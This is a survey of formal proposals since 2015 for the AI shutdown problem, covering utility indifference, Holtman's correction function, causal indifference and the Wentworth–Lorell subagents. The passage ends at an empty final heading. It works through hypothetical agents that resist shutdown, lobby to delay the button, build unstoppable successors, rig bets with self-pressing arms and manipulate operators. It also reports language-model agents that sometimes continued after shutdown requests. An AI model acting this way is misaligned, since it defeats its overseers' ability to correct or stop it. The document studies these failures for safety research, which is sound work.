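# Formal solutions to the AI shutdown problem proposed since 2015

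## The shutdown problem and the 2015 solution that failed

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that pursues a goal competently, shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, and tries neither to prevent the press nor to cause it. It is part of the wider topic of corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction by people with the authority to give it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) stated the problem formally. Three of its four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, worked at Oxford. They studied shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction and simple enough to describe in a few equations. They had no plan to fit literal buttons to machines. They proved that one promising way of balancing the agent's incentives fails.

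### Why a maximiser resists the button

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an expected utility maximiser picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Suppose an agent runs a factory and its utility function U counts cars. If someone switches the agent off, the factory makes fewer cars, so the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't value its own existence.

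The same reasoning leads the agent to protect its goal. Suppose the programmers realise that they should have asked for some other function, U\*. A future version of the agent that maximises U\* will make fewer cars, so the agent rates the change badly, because it judges only by U. This holds even if the agent knows that its programmers meant U\*. That knowledge only gives it a reason to let them believe it is already maximising U\*.

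*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the same conflict with an agent that learns its values by asking. The agent gives equal weight to baking cakes and to killing people, and it can produce either one cake or three deaths. It foresees that if it asks which is right, the answer will be cake. Asking therefore leads to one cake at full weight, a utility of 1, while not asking leads to three deaths at half weight, a utility of 1.5, so the agent does not ask.

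A programmer can write a shutdown routine into the code, but Arbital's explanatory article *Utility indifference* points out that an agent able to rewrite itself would remove the routine because it interferes with making cars. Soares and colleagues think penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button work little better. The agent still has its original incentive, and the penalty leads it to look for forms of manipulation that the programmers' definition does not cover.

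None of this would matter much if the utility function U were right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example in which it may be wrong. The AI system treats human orders as evidence about what the human values, a design that obeys shutdown orders under ideal assumptions. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error has corrupted the system's reward function, and in half of those cases the system heads for an outcome worth −50 whatever the human orders. This contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game, and since the human can never gain more than 2, the total is negative. Adding an off-switch that the system may decline to obey doesn't change this. If the code forces the system to obey, the human can secure an average of 0.9, but the losses return if the system can find a way around the point where the switch operates.

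It is disputed how far this reasoning applies beyond idealised maximisers. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek power, including by staying in operation. He also proves that without information about an agent's final goals, its options often cannot be ranked by power, so the claim may predict rather little, except for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects more strongly. He argues that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human wishes, and that survival can serve one of them without serving the whole set. This seems correct as a criticism of arguments that run from shutdown resistance to existential catastrophe, but the engineering problem arises under much weaker assumptions. People want a shutdown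 button for cases where the agent's goal has turned out wrong, and in those cases respect for human wishes may be missing.

Current language-model agents mostly stop when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and tested seven models. Overall non-compliance ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% across task sets, and the highest rate for one model on one set was 11.7%. Some agents verified that the request came from their trusted operator but continued anyway, citing unfinished work. These systems do not maximise a utility function that anyone wrote down, so the figures are evidence about how urgent the problem is but do not change the mathematics.

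### The model and the five requirements

In the formal model, the agent takes a first action, a1, and observes whether the programmers respond by pressing the shutdown button. It then takes a second action, a2, which may be to shut down. The probability of a press can depend on a1, which is how the model represents manipulation.

Two utility functions come with the set-up. The normal utility function, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at saying what they want, and they do not trust it. The shutdown utility function, U_S, scores how well the agent shuts down. The task is to combine them into a single function U such that an agent maximising U meets five requirements, or desiderata:

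1. It has an incentive to shut down after a press.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents, successors included, only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The requirements concern incentives, so an agent that has a reason to block the button fails the second one even if it lacks the means. The third, that the agent have no incentive to cause a press, is the least obvious. It is there because an agent that wants the button pressed may do something harmful to provoke a press. Thorstad drops this requirement because an agent about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

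The obvious way to combine the functions is to use U_N if the button is not pressed and U_S if it is. The agent's behavior then depends on c, the value it assigns to a proper shutdown. Suppose the agent can make 10 cars and expects a press with probability 0.5. By giving up one car, it can persuade the programmers not to press the button, which lowers that probability to 0.1. Leaving them alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c, and persuading them is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, so the agent persuades them whenever c is below 7.75. If it could instead give up the car to provoke them, raising the probability to 0.9, it would do so whenever c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that for any manipulation of either kind that requires giving something up, some value of c makes it worthwhile.

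Setting c at exactly 10 removes both incentives here, however easy manipulation becomes, but c has to change whenever the agent's prospects do. If the factory receives a windfall, the agent will again prefer to avoid shutdown, and after a fire it will prefer to be shut down.

### The correction term

The 2015 design, a variation on a technique of Armstrong's, makes it move. The approach goes by the name of utility indifference, since the aim is that a press and no press should be worth the same to the agent. With no press, U equals U_N. After a press, U equals U_S plus a correction term that depends on the first action:

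f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

Here E is the expected value, the bar means "given that", and the part after the semicolon is the action taken. The first half of the term adds the value the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second half subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. If the agent expects an action to produce 10 cars without a press, and shutting down is worth 3, the correction is 7, so the agent expects 10 either way.

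After a press the agent does shut down. By then a1 lies in the past, f(a1) is a constant, and adding a constant to every option leaves the best option where it was. So the design meets desideratum 1. Before the press, the two terms in U_S cancel and the whole calculation collapses:

E[U; a1] = P(press) × (E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1)) + P(no press) × E[U_N | no press; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1]

The agent will not give up any expected U_N solely to make a press more or less likely, which appears to satisfy desiderata 2 and 3 as well. But the right-hand side is also exactly what a U_N-maximiser would compute if it were certain that nobody would ever press the button. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this sort of behaviour effective disbelief. Both failures arise because the agent chooses as though a press were impossible, even though it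 may know that one is likely.

### No reason to keep other machines obedient

Suppose the agent is writing software for a fleet of assembly robots, which are created agents separate from the agent itself. With one version of the software, the robots make 10 cars and ignore the shutdown signal, while with another they make 9.9 cars and obey it. Let U_S be 0 if everything stops properly and −1,000 if the robots keep working despite the signal.

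For the disobedient robots, the correction term is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so after a press the agent's total is −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. For the obedient robots, the correction term and the total are both 9.9. The agent therefore builds the disobedient robots, and would still do so if the penalty were a million. Because the correction term subtracts U_S, it cancels the penalty for any damage the agent does to its own capacity for shutdown. Soares and colleagues state as a theorem that the agent prefers the action that is better by U_N, however small the gain and however large the loss by U_S, so the design fails desideratum 4 outright.

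Carey and Everitt (2023) argue in *Human Control* that utility indifference gives the desired result only if the agent can still obey at its second action, whatever first action it favours. This condition excludes the cases people worry about, in which the agent's first action leaves it unable to obey.

This failure is the harder of the two to repair because it follows from one of the designers' own requirements. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser until the shutdown button is pressed will take the extra tenth of a car, so desideratum 5, read strictly, conflicts with desideratum 4.

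### Managing the news

The second failure requires only one machine and an unlucky outcome. Suppose the factory agent can choose between a sure plan that yields 10 cars and a gamble that yields 20 cars with probability 0.3 and none otherwise. The gamble yields 6 cars on average, so a sensible agent declines it. Now suppose the agent can add a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the gamble loses, and that nobody else will press it.

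The agent ranks its first actions by E[U_N | no press; a1]. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the gamble wins, so the probability of winning given no press is 1 and the gamble is worth 20. The agent therefore builds the arm and gambles. In seven cases out of ten, it gets no cars and causes its own shutdown. The agent values these cases at 20 as well, because the correction term adds the utility it would have expected without a press.

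The formula uses the wrong kind of "given". Conditioning on no press means learning that the button was not pressed and revising everything else accordingly. Because a loss would have triggered the arm, an unpressed button is evidence of a win. The alternative is an intervention, written do(no press). Carey and Everitt define an intervention as replacing the function that determines a variable with a constant, which cuts the variable off from its causes and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Under do(no press), the button stays up even if the arm swings at it, so its position gives the agent no evidence about the gamble, and the probability of winning stays at 0.3.

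| First action | Expected cars given no press | Expected cars under do(no press) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure plan | 10 | 10 |
| Gamble, no arm | 6 | 6 |
| Gamble with arm | 20 | 6 |

The two columns differ only where the agent has made the button press depend on luck. An agent that chooses by the first column takes the gamble with the arm, while one that chooses by the second keeps its 10 cars.

In the original example, a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails, and an arm presses the button on tails. Soares and colleagues describe such an agent as managing the news, a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it against theories that recommend whichever action would be the best news to receive. The arm violates desideratum 3. Conversely, an agent that expects people to press the button after a great success, as measured by U_N, has an incentive to stop them or to change them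 so that they no longer want to, which violates desideratum 2. An agent that cannot reach the button might commit itself to doing damage after every disappointment so that somebody else will press it.

*Corrigibility* suggests that counterfactual reasoning might fix this second failure, and a later design, causal indifference, uses do(). But intervention alone does not fix the first failure. An agent that ranks its actions by E[U_N | do(no press); a1] declines the gamble, but it still gives no weight to anything that happens after a press and still builds the robots that ignore the signal.

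### What would count as progress

A later proposal must therefore make the agent both decline the gamble and give up the tenth of a car for robots that obey. It must also specify how much the agent should give up in such cases. "Whatever it takes" is a poor answer, because the agent could then spend its time repeatedly checking that it can shut down instead of doing the useful work required by desideratum 5.

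The result should also hold in a setting harder than one with two actions and one button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) uses a model with many steps, and *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that the difficulty extends to agents that do not maximise expected utility.

Carey argues that safety guarantees should depend only on something like one small verified module working correctly, whereas the existing theorems on value learning require the agent's whole reward function and all its prior beliefs to be free of error. This is a fair demand, because the button is there in case U_N is wrong, and a method that is safe only if U_N is right fails in exactly that case. Every proposal that starts from U_S also assumes that somebody can say what shutting down means. That is far from clear for an agent halfway through putting up a building, because halting the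 cranes at once may endanger the people underneath.

The five desiderata also don't cover everything one might want. Holtman reports an agent that provably satisfies all five but is still less corrigible than its designers would like. For example, Carey and Everitt point out that an agent with no incentive to influence the shutdown button may also have no incentive to tell the person beside the button what they need to know to press it in time.

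## Holtman's correction function and the dispute over it

Holtman, a computing scientist in Eindhoven, claims that his agent meets all five desiderata and a sixth that he adds. He developed the design, a simulator and the proofs at the same time. In his test world, the correction function removes the agent's reason to influence the button press. Critics dispute whether it also keeps the agent from building machines that ignore the button, and the answer depends largely on how those machines learn of the press.

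### The car factory

The agent runs an assembly line that can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric cars in each time step. Each petrol car gives a reward of 2 until people press a button to stop petrol car production, and −2 afterwards. Each electric car always gives a reward of 1. If the agent doesn't influence them, people press the button at the end of step 6. The agent can also build 9 petrol cars and use the remaining capacity for lobbying, which makes people press the button earlier or later. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9.

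Holtman simulated an agent that predicts this world perfectly over 25 steps. Without any correction, the agent switches to electric cars when people press the button, but it uses whatever lobbying power it has to delay the press. If one act of lobbying delays the press by 0.2 steps, the agent lobbies once. If one act delays it by 2 steps, the agent lobbies in every second step from the sixth onwards, and people never press the button.

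Raising the score of an electric car after the press to 2 stops the lobbying, but raising it to 2.5 makes the agent lobby for an earlier press. The fixed value c in the 2015 model had the same weakness. The new design, like the 2015 correction term, has the agent work out the balance. With the correction, the simulated agent builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars from then on, whether its lobbying power is 0.2 or 5.

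### How the correction works

R_N and R_S are the rewards per step before and after the press. R'_N is R_N plus an extra term g, which is zero for now. V(r, r x) stands for the total discounted reward, scored by r, that an agent pursuing r collects from the state of the world x onwards. In the first step after the press the agent receives R_S plus a single payment:

f_c = V(R'_N, R'_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x)

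After that it receives R_S alone. The payment doesn't depend on anything the agent does from then on, so the agent acts as an R_S-maximiser and desideratum 1 holds. Its total from the moment of the press is

V(R_S, R_S x) + V(R'_N, R'_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x) = V(R'_N, R'_N x)

which is what it would have collected by carrying on with its old goal.

If the factory runs forever, which keeps the numbers round, petrol cars at 20 per step are worth 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200 under R_N, and electric cars at 10 per step are worth 100 under R_S. The correction is therefore 100, which brings the agent's total after a press to 100 + 100 = 200. Working back one step at a time, the agent can replace everything after a press, in any possible future, with the value of continuing under R'_N. The date of the press then drops out of the sum, and lobbying loses the agent a petrol car and gains it nothing. The proof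 uses this substitution along every possible future to conclude that, until the press, the agent chooses exactly as an R'_N-maximiser would.

The 2015 correction term went back to the action before the button press and took an expectation conditional on no press following. When the agent can predict the press with certainty, that condition has probability zero and the expectation is undefined. Holtman had the simulator use zero for the undefined value, and the agent lobbied. Dropping the conditions helped only when lobbying power was low. Without them, the formula replayed the last action before the press. In one case that action produced 9 petrol cars, worth 18 under R_N and −18 under R_S, and the difference gave the agent a spurious bonus of 36. The agent lobbied to collect this bonus early.

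Because f_c starts from the state after the press, it avoids both problems, and it also evaluates the gamble with the button-pressing arm using the actual odds. When a win doubles production and a loss yields nothing, the agent declines at a winning probability of 0.4, where the 2015 agent still gambles. At 0.5 it is indifferent, and at 0.6 it accepts the bet along with the arm, which violates desideratum 3. This is a fairly mild failure, since the bet raises expected production and the simulation supplies the arm without using any resources. If the agent could place the same bet without the arm, and building the arm took any resources, it would not build it.

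In the first half of f_c, the agent keeps pursuing R'_N while the button stays pressed. The result equals the value the agent would have obtained if the button had never been pressed only if nothing else in the world reacts to the button. This condition becomes important with created agents.

### Protecting the goal from change

The agent's reward function is part of the simulated world, where the agent or anything else can alter it. Like other maximisers, the agent has a reason to protect its goal. Holtman proves that it also protects R_S, which is more surprising because R_S seems to have no influence on the agent before the button is pressed.

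Suppose the agent could rewrite itself so that it kept building petrol cars after the button press. Under R_S those cars are worth −200. The correction still adds 200 and subtracts the 100 that a faithful R_S-maximiser would have earned, for a total of −100. Leaving the function alone is worth 200. The rewrite lowers the agent's total because the subtracted amount is fixed at what a faithful agent could have achieved, however badly the rewritten agent does.

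The proofs assume three constraints. C1 requires that the agent's best actions always include one that leaves its reward function unchanged. C2 requires that a reward function give the same scores whichever function is installed in the agent. C3 requires that the physical world behave the same way whichever function is installed.

C1 fails if somebody offers a large enough bribe. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars for deleting f_c. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying. A fine of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. However, with a fine that large, the agent may spend heavily on protecting itself from meteorites, and it would give two cars to anyone who made a barely credible threat to alter its function.

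Dropping C3 creates another problem, which Holtman discovered when he could not complete the proof without that constraint. The agent can build a device that checks whether R_S is installed in its core and, if so, halves electric car production. The device never goes off in reality, because the agent's core contains the combined function R and not R_S alone, but it does go off in the imagined future used to compute the second half of f_c. This reduces the amount subtracted from 100 to 50 and raises the agent's total when the button is pressed from 200 to 250. The agent then lobbies for an early press to collect the gain sooner. The paper calls this behavior virtual self-sabotage.

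Shielding the core and surrounding it with noise generators would make the device useless, though an agent with a mistaken theory of physics might build one anyway. The better repair is a revised correction, f_cT, which leaves the same function R physically in place in both imagined futures and swaps the goal only in the calculation, so the device has nothing to detect. The proof for f_cT needs only a version of C1.

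### Equipment for after the press

Before the button press, the corrected agent invests as if its petrol business will last forever. It will stop production in step 6 to improve the petrol line even though it knows that people will press the button at the end of that step, and so will never use the improvement. This is wasteful, but it is more serious that the agent neglects the equipment needed for R_S. In another run, a process will disable electric production at step 10 unless the agent gives up one car at step 3 to prevent it. The agent doesn't, and it stands idle soon after the press.

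Holtman therefore adds desideratum 6, that the agent must have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators it needs for a minimally successful shutdown. He replaces the placeholder g in R'_N with g_c, a penalty of 10,000 for every step in which V(R_S, R_S x) is below 5, meaning that an R_S-maximiser taking over at that step could not reach a score of 5. With this penalty, the agent gives up the car. Since g_c is part of R'_N, it also appears in the first half of f_c, so the correction at the button press still balances.

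The correction function alone does not satisfy desiderata 2 and 3. It makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed, so the agent may press or disable the button if doing so takes no resources. If either act happened to raise car production by 1%, the agent would do it. Holtman wants designers to make interference take substantial resources. In one arrangement, a control centre regularly sends signed messages that permit the agent to keep using R_N, and people "press the button" by stopping the messages. To disable this button, the agent would have to steal or crack a cryptographic key.

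### Would the agent build machines that ignore the button?

The simulations include a second assembly line, run by a created agent, that adds 10 petrol cars per step. For the same cost, the main agent can build a version that stops when it sends a signal or one that never stops. With f_c alone it is indifferent between them, and with g_c it builds the one that stops. Giving the agent only 90% of the correction also leads it to build the stoppable line, but a press is then worth 190 to it instead of 200, so it again has a weak incentive to lobby.

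John Wentworth thinks Holtman's design basically doesn't work. He gave his reasons in the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), a post presenting his and David Lorell's own design. He argues that until the button is pressed, the agent acts like an R'_N-maximiser that expects to remain one, so it has no reason to make its successors obey a shutdown button. He suspected that the proof about guarding R_S overlooks the way f_c cancels R_S. That suspicion seems mistaken, as the numbers for the rewritten agent show. But the proof covers changes to the agent's own reward function, not a separate machine elsewhere in the factory. The petrol cars that machine makes lower a faithful R_S-maximiser's score as much as they lower the agent's own, so the loss does cancel.

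A reader defended the design by pointing to the second assembly line, and offered to program any counterexample. Wentworth supplied one in which the agent makes a single choice, at the start, between two machines. The first makes one petrol car per step forever. The second does the same until people press the button, then switches to electric cars.

If the button is pressed after six steps, the first machine is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 under R_N, and the second is worth 20 − 10 × 0.9^6, or about 14.7. The correction does not reduce this gap, because at the press it gives the agent whatever R'_N would yield from that state onwards, and in that state the button is down and the second machine is making electric cars. So without g_c the agent prefers the machine that ignores the button, and the objection holds.

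Each side is right about the case it considers. The simulation found indifference because its stop signal comes from the main agent. In the future used to calculate f_c, the main agent is still pursuing R'_N and never sends the signal, so the stoppable line builds petrol cars forever and scores the same as the unstoppable one.

Wentworth's objection, taken exactly as he describes it, does not survive the addition of g_c. He expected it to, though he was less confident of this. The first machine is worth −20 under R_S, which is below the floor of 5, so the agent incurs the penalty at every step forever, for a total of about 100,000 after discounting. The second machine also starts below the floor, because its petrol cars lower its value under R_S even before the press. It rises above the floor one step before the press, and its penalties total about 41,000. The agent therefore now prefers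 the second machine, which is the obedient one. But if it could choose a third machine that made electric cars from the start, it would prefer that one, which scores 10 and incurs no penalty. The agent would then be giving up petrol cars before anyone asked it to, which is hard to reconcile with desideratum 5.

If the machine stands beside a working factory, the agent goes back to preferring the machine that ignores the button. The factory's own line could earn 100 under R_S, and one disobedient machine lowers this to 80. That is far above the floor, so no penalty applies.

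| Design and setting | Value of machine that ignores the button | Value of machine that obeys it | Agent builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_c alone | 20 | 14.7 | the one that ignores it |
| f_c and g_c, no other production | about −100,000 | about −41,000 | the one that obeys |
| f_c and g_c, beside a working factory | 20 | 14.7 | the one that ignores it |

The factory can have four such machines before a fifth triggers the penalty, and a factory ten times the size can have forty-nine. In the simulation, g_c worked because the unstoppable line was large. Its −20 per step outweighed the 10 that the main line could earn from electric cars and pulled the total below the floor. So g_c reverses the preference in some cases, but it protects a minimum level of success after the press and doesn't require any particular machine to obey. A floor just under 100 would trigger the penalty at the first disobedient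 machine. But setting it would require knowing beforehand how much the factory can achieve under R_S, and f_c was supposed to make that kind of hand-tuning unnecessary. Even the reader who defended the design conceded that its constant penalties "are not great".

The penalty also depends on what R_S measures. Holtman gives the example of a created agent that makes only petrol engines. R_S counts finished cars, so neither R_S nor g_c gives any reason to make this agent stoppable. In such cases he relies on what he calls an emergent incentive. An agent in an uncertain world doesn't know which sub-goals it will pursue later, so it should want created agents that it can stop and redirect. He assumes this incentive will be enough to satisfy desideratum 4, but would welcome further safeguards.

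The assumption is plausible, but it gives the agent a reason to build machines that obey the agent, not machines that obey the button. Since R_S doesn't count engines, the main agent would have no reason to send the engine plant a stop signal after the button is pressed. If the plant responded to the button directly, the agent would treat that as a drawback before the press, as it does with the second machine in Wentworth's case.

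Machines that do obey the button can give the agent a reason to delay the press. Suppose the working factory already has ten of them and one act of lobbying delays the press by one step. Moving the press from step 6 to step 7 raises the value of each machine by about 0.53, or 5.3 for all ten, while lobbying means giving up one petrol car, worth 2. The agent therefore lobbies, and g_c doesn't prevent it because the factory is well above the floor. The arguments for desiderata 2 and 3 assume that R_N by itself gives no reason to manipulate the button. Ten obedient machines make that assumption false, so meeting desideratum 4 in this way undermines desideratum 2.

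The exchange ended with Wentworth's case, and nobody posted a simulation of it. In a separate discussion, Holtman observed that a critic can always break a safety scheme by inventing an environment in which it fails. This is a fair response to some of his own examples, such as an unstoppable weasel that chews through the agent's wiring, but a weak one to Wentworth's case, because desideratum 4 is about situations like a factory agent building another machine.

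### The later versions

Holtman came to think that full shutdown was the wrong target, because designers would have to specify a safe shutdown before the agent starts. His 2020 paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, describes an agent that accepts updates to its reward function while it runs. R_S then only has to make the agent adopt an authorised new R_N quickly, and the new R_N can specify which engine plant to close and how. Holtman adds that people can change the function repeatedly, which the 2015 mathematics did not allow.

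The 2020 paper leaves out the mathematics of protecting the reward function, which shortens its definitions and proofs. It also describes the agent that provably satisfies all six desiderata but still does some "lobbying for other reasons". Other machines wired to the button would give the agent one such reason. That reason remains even if the button updates the agent instead of stopping it, because the agent will care when the update happens if other machines change their behaviour on the same day.

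*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the same family of agents more simply. Holtman says they maximise utility in a pretend model of the world, and that designers must choose the world in which an agent should judge the consequences of its actions. He has also revised his explanation of why the 2015 design failed. In 2019 he partly blamed a model in which nothing could alter the agent's utility function, so the agent had no reason to protect it. He now thinks the main error was using a conditional probability instead of a counterfactual.

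This explains the gamble well, but for created agents one must also decide what the pretend world holds fixed. The 2019 agent's pretend world holds the agent's own goal fixed. The button still goes down, the obedient machine still switches to electric cars, and the agent scores that machine lower for switching. Under do(no press), the button stays up, so both of Wentworth's machines are worth 20. The agent no longer prefers the disobedient machine, but it also has no reason to choose the obedient one.

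## Causal indifference and the Wentworth–Lorell subagents

Until the shutdown button is pressed, Holtman's agent plans as though its normal goal will last forever, so it has little reason to build machines that shut down when the button is pressed. Causal indifference includes the shutdown goal in the agent's plans from the start, and uses the do() operator to make the agent indifferent to which of the two goals it ends up pursuing.

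### Two goals under two interventions

The idea grew out of attempts to repair Armstrong's early work on indifference. Suppose designers give U_N and U_S fixed weights, say 0.75 and 0.25, whatever the real probability of a press. The agent then seems to have nothing to gain by changing that probability. As Arbital explains, this still fails if the agent conditions on the button in the ordinary way, because it can manage the news by tying the press to bad luck. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed replacing both conditions with interventions. With a weight q on the normal goal, the agent ranks its first actions by

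q × E[U_N | do(no press); a1] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(press); a1]

Once the agent has seen the button, it maximises U_S if the button was pressed and U_N if it wasn't. The expected values of U_N and U_S don't depend on how likely a press is, so the agent won't give anything up to change that likelihood.

The formula also gives the right answer about the assembly robots that defeated the 2015 design. With q at one half, the disobedient robots are worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −495 and the obedient ones 0.5 × 9.9 = 4.95, so the agent gives up a tenth of a car and builds the obedient robots. It chooses the disobedient ones only if q is above about 0.9999, where the design becomes a variant of utility indifference.

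The weight q can make the agent less productive in ordinary work, which is a clear loss on desideratum 5. Suppose the agent can commit to a production plan now, which yields 10 cars if the button isn't pressed and a messy shutdown worth −4 if it is. Or it can wait to see whether the button is pressed, which yields 8 cars if it isn't and a clean shutdown worth 0 if it is. At q = 0.5, committing scores 3 and waiting scores 4, so the agent waits, even if the real chance of a press is one in a thousand.

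In *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, Taylor (2016) proposes that the intervention can be replaced with a rare random event. A three-sided die that the agent can't see has a tiny probability of triggering a hidden mechanism that holds the button up, and the same probability of triggering one that pushes it down. Otherwise it does nothing. The agent's utility counts only in the two rare cases, when no one can change the button's position by pushing, so the agent has no reason to push the button or to guard it.

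Armstrong and O'Rourke give a more practical version. A robot hands out wristbands to concert guests who look old enough to drink, and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to somebody wearing one, so it gives everybody a wristband. A human checks the age of a random 1% of guests. The remedy is to make drinks affect the robot's reward only for those guests, with the sign of the reward depending on their real age. The robot then does best by judging every guest honestly, because it can't influence who is checked or how old they are.

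### Bad bets and angry operators

Taylor's own verdict on causal indifference was that it fails, for two reasons.

The agent makes bad bets because it treats the button's position as independent of whether anyone pushes it. Suppose there is an even chance that the operator will push the button, and the button always works. A dealer offers the agent, for one car, a ticket that pays three cars if the operator pushes the button and it stays up. Under do(no press), the button stays up whatever the operator does, so the agent values the ticket at 1.5 cars and buys it, even though the ticket can never pay out.

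The other problem, which Yudkowsky pointed out to Taylor, is more serious. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the operator will push the button, and that an operator who pushes it and sees nothing happen will blow up the factory. Under do(no press), the agent expects 8 cars instead of 10. If it can manipulate the operator into leaving the explosives alone by giving up one car, it expects 9. Under do(press), it shuts down anyway and nobody needs explosives. So the agent manipulates the operator, and people lose their backup way to stop it. Telling them never to use force if the button fails would remove the motive, but Taylor calls that brittle and unrealistic.

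She traces both problems to the agent ignoring almost all the cases that really occur, in which a button goes down because somebody pushes it. She would prefer a form of indifference without a causal counterfactual, but is quite unsure that one exists.

### What the person at the button knows

Carey and Everitt instead ask what behaviour would keep people safe whatever the agent's incentives. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. Obedience means that P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1, where shutdown includes every agent it has created. The human is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, on the information available, stopping the agent has the higher expected utility. Caution means that shutting the agent down would not leave people below a neutral level of utility, which stops the agent from protecting itself by becoming indispensable.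 They prove that a shutdown instructable agent never leaves people worse off than neutral in expectation.

Causal indifference produces such an agent if two conditions hold. The first is modest, requiring only that at least one obedient policy exists, since a large enough penalty in U_S then steers the agent towards obedience. The second is that the policies the agent favours already ensure vigilance and caution, which assumes most of what one would want to prove. Both halves of the formula fix the button's position, so nothing the operator learns can affect it, and the agent has no reason to tell the operator anything.

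In their counterexample, the operator wants the system off half the time and, if left alone, asks for shutdown in exactly those cases. Manipulating the operator earns the agent a little extra reward, but it also makes the operator sometimes fail to ask for shutdown when they should, which lowers the operator's utility by 4. The causally indifferent agent manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever instruction it receives, and the operator's expected utility is −1/4. The agent manipulates only for the extra reward, and the lost request is a side effect.

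Carey and Everitt's own algorithm treats obedience, vigilance and caution as hard constraints. Applying it directly requires the human's true utility function, and they concede that anyone who had that function would have much less need for a shutdown instruction.

### Two subagents with a veto

With a fixed q, the designers have to decide how many cars an orderly shutdown is worth. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell replace the fixed weight with a negotiation between two subagents. The normal subagent maximises E[U_N | do(no press)] and the shutdown subagent maximises E[U_S | do(press)], both conditional on the agent's observations. Either subagent can veto any action, in which case the agent takes a default action instead. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents reason well and can make binding contracts, and that neither regards the default as its best possible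 outcome.

They make three claims about this agent. The first is that the subagents will bet all their later influence on whether the button is pressed. The normal subagent agrees to follow the shutdown subagent's preferences after a press, which it believes will never happen. The shutdown subagent believes the button will be pressed, so it agrees to follow the normal subagent's preferences if it isn't. Each expects to give up nothing. After a press the agent therefore acts entirely on U_S, as desideratum 1 requires.

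The second claim is that no first action will score below the default on either measure. Suppose that doing nothing leaves an old production line running, which makes 2 cars and is awkward to stop. Newer robots can park themselves neatly on a signal. Given the bet, each subagent expects to control the second step, and the options might look like this:

| First action | U_N under do(no press) | U_S under do(press) | Result |
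|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (default) | 2 | 5 | follows any veto |
| Build robots that ignore the signal | 10 | −1,000 | shutdown subagent vetoes |
| Dismantle the old line at once | 0 | 8 | normal subagent vetoes |
| Build robots that obey the signal | 9.9 | 6 | survives |
| Build obedient robots and talk the operators out of pressing | 8.9 | 6 | survives |
| Build obedient robots and wall up the button room for storage | 9.95 | 6 | survives |

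The unstoppable robots are ruled out, which the 2015 design could not achieve. But this depends on the default. If doing nothing meant leaving a furnace unattended, with a U_S of −2,000, the unstoppable robots would improve on the default by both measures and would not be ruled out. The choice would then depend on bargaining power, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest giving most of that to the normal subagent.

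Wentworth and Lorell's third claim is that the agent won't try to influence the button. The vetoes don't ensure this, since neither subagent would veto talking the operators out of pressing it. The agent rejects that option because it wastes a car and neither subagent expects it to affect the button.

One commenter tried to refute the claim with a lottery that somebody else enters the agent in. A win is worth 6 under U_N and −6 under U_S, and it also gives the agent control of the button. Two other cases, one with a press and one without, are each as likely as a win and worth 0 to both subagents. If the agent leaves the button unpressed after a win instead of pressing it, the average of U_N over the cases without a press rises from 0 to 3, and the average of U_S over the cases with a press rises from −3 to 0. Both subagents gain, so they should agree to the plan. Wentworth replied that these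 averages condition on the button, whereas under do() neither subagent regards control of the button as control of anything. The commenter accepted the point.

### Bets against outsiders

Wentworth and Lorell are least confident of the third claim, because the agent might acquire a stake in the button through bets with outsiders who model it correctly. Taylor repeated her earlier objection in the comments that such an outsider can take the agent's money. Wentworth's first idea for a fix was to add a subagent that uses the ordinary world model and cares only about profit on the agent's internal betting market. This would pull the agent's probabilities back towards the truth. He had no good argument either way on whether this subagent would give the agent a reason to influence the button. The worry seems well founded, since a subagent that profits from a press and knows what causes presses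 has a reason to bring one about.

Thornley objected that both subagents must be badly mistaken about the probability of shutdown, and that this mistake may be hard to maintain or may distort their other beliefs. Wentworth agreed that this is a drawback. He also expects the two subagents together to behave like some kind of single maximiser, and the probability it appears to assign to a button press to depend mostly on their relative bargaining power rather than on the evidence. The design therefore closely resembles causal indifference, with q set by negotiation between the subagents. Everitt noted the resemblance to Taylor's work.

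Taylor's exploding factory example therefore also applies here. Manipulating the operator raises the normal subagent's score from 8 to 9 and doesn't change the shutdown subagent's score, so neither subagent vetoes it.

### Nash bargaining without do()

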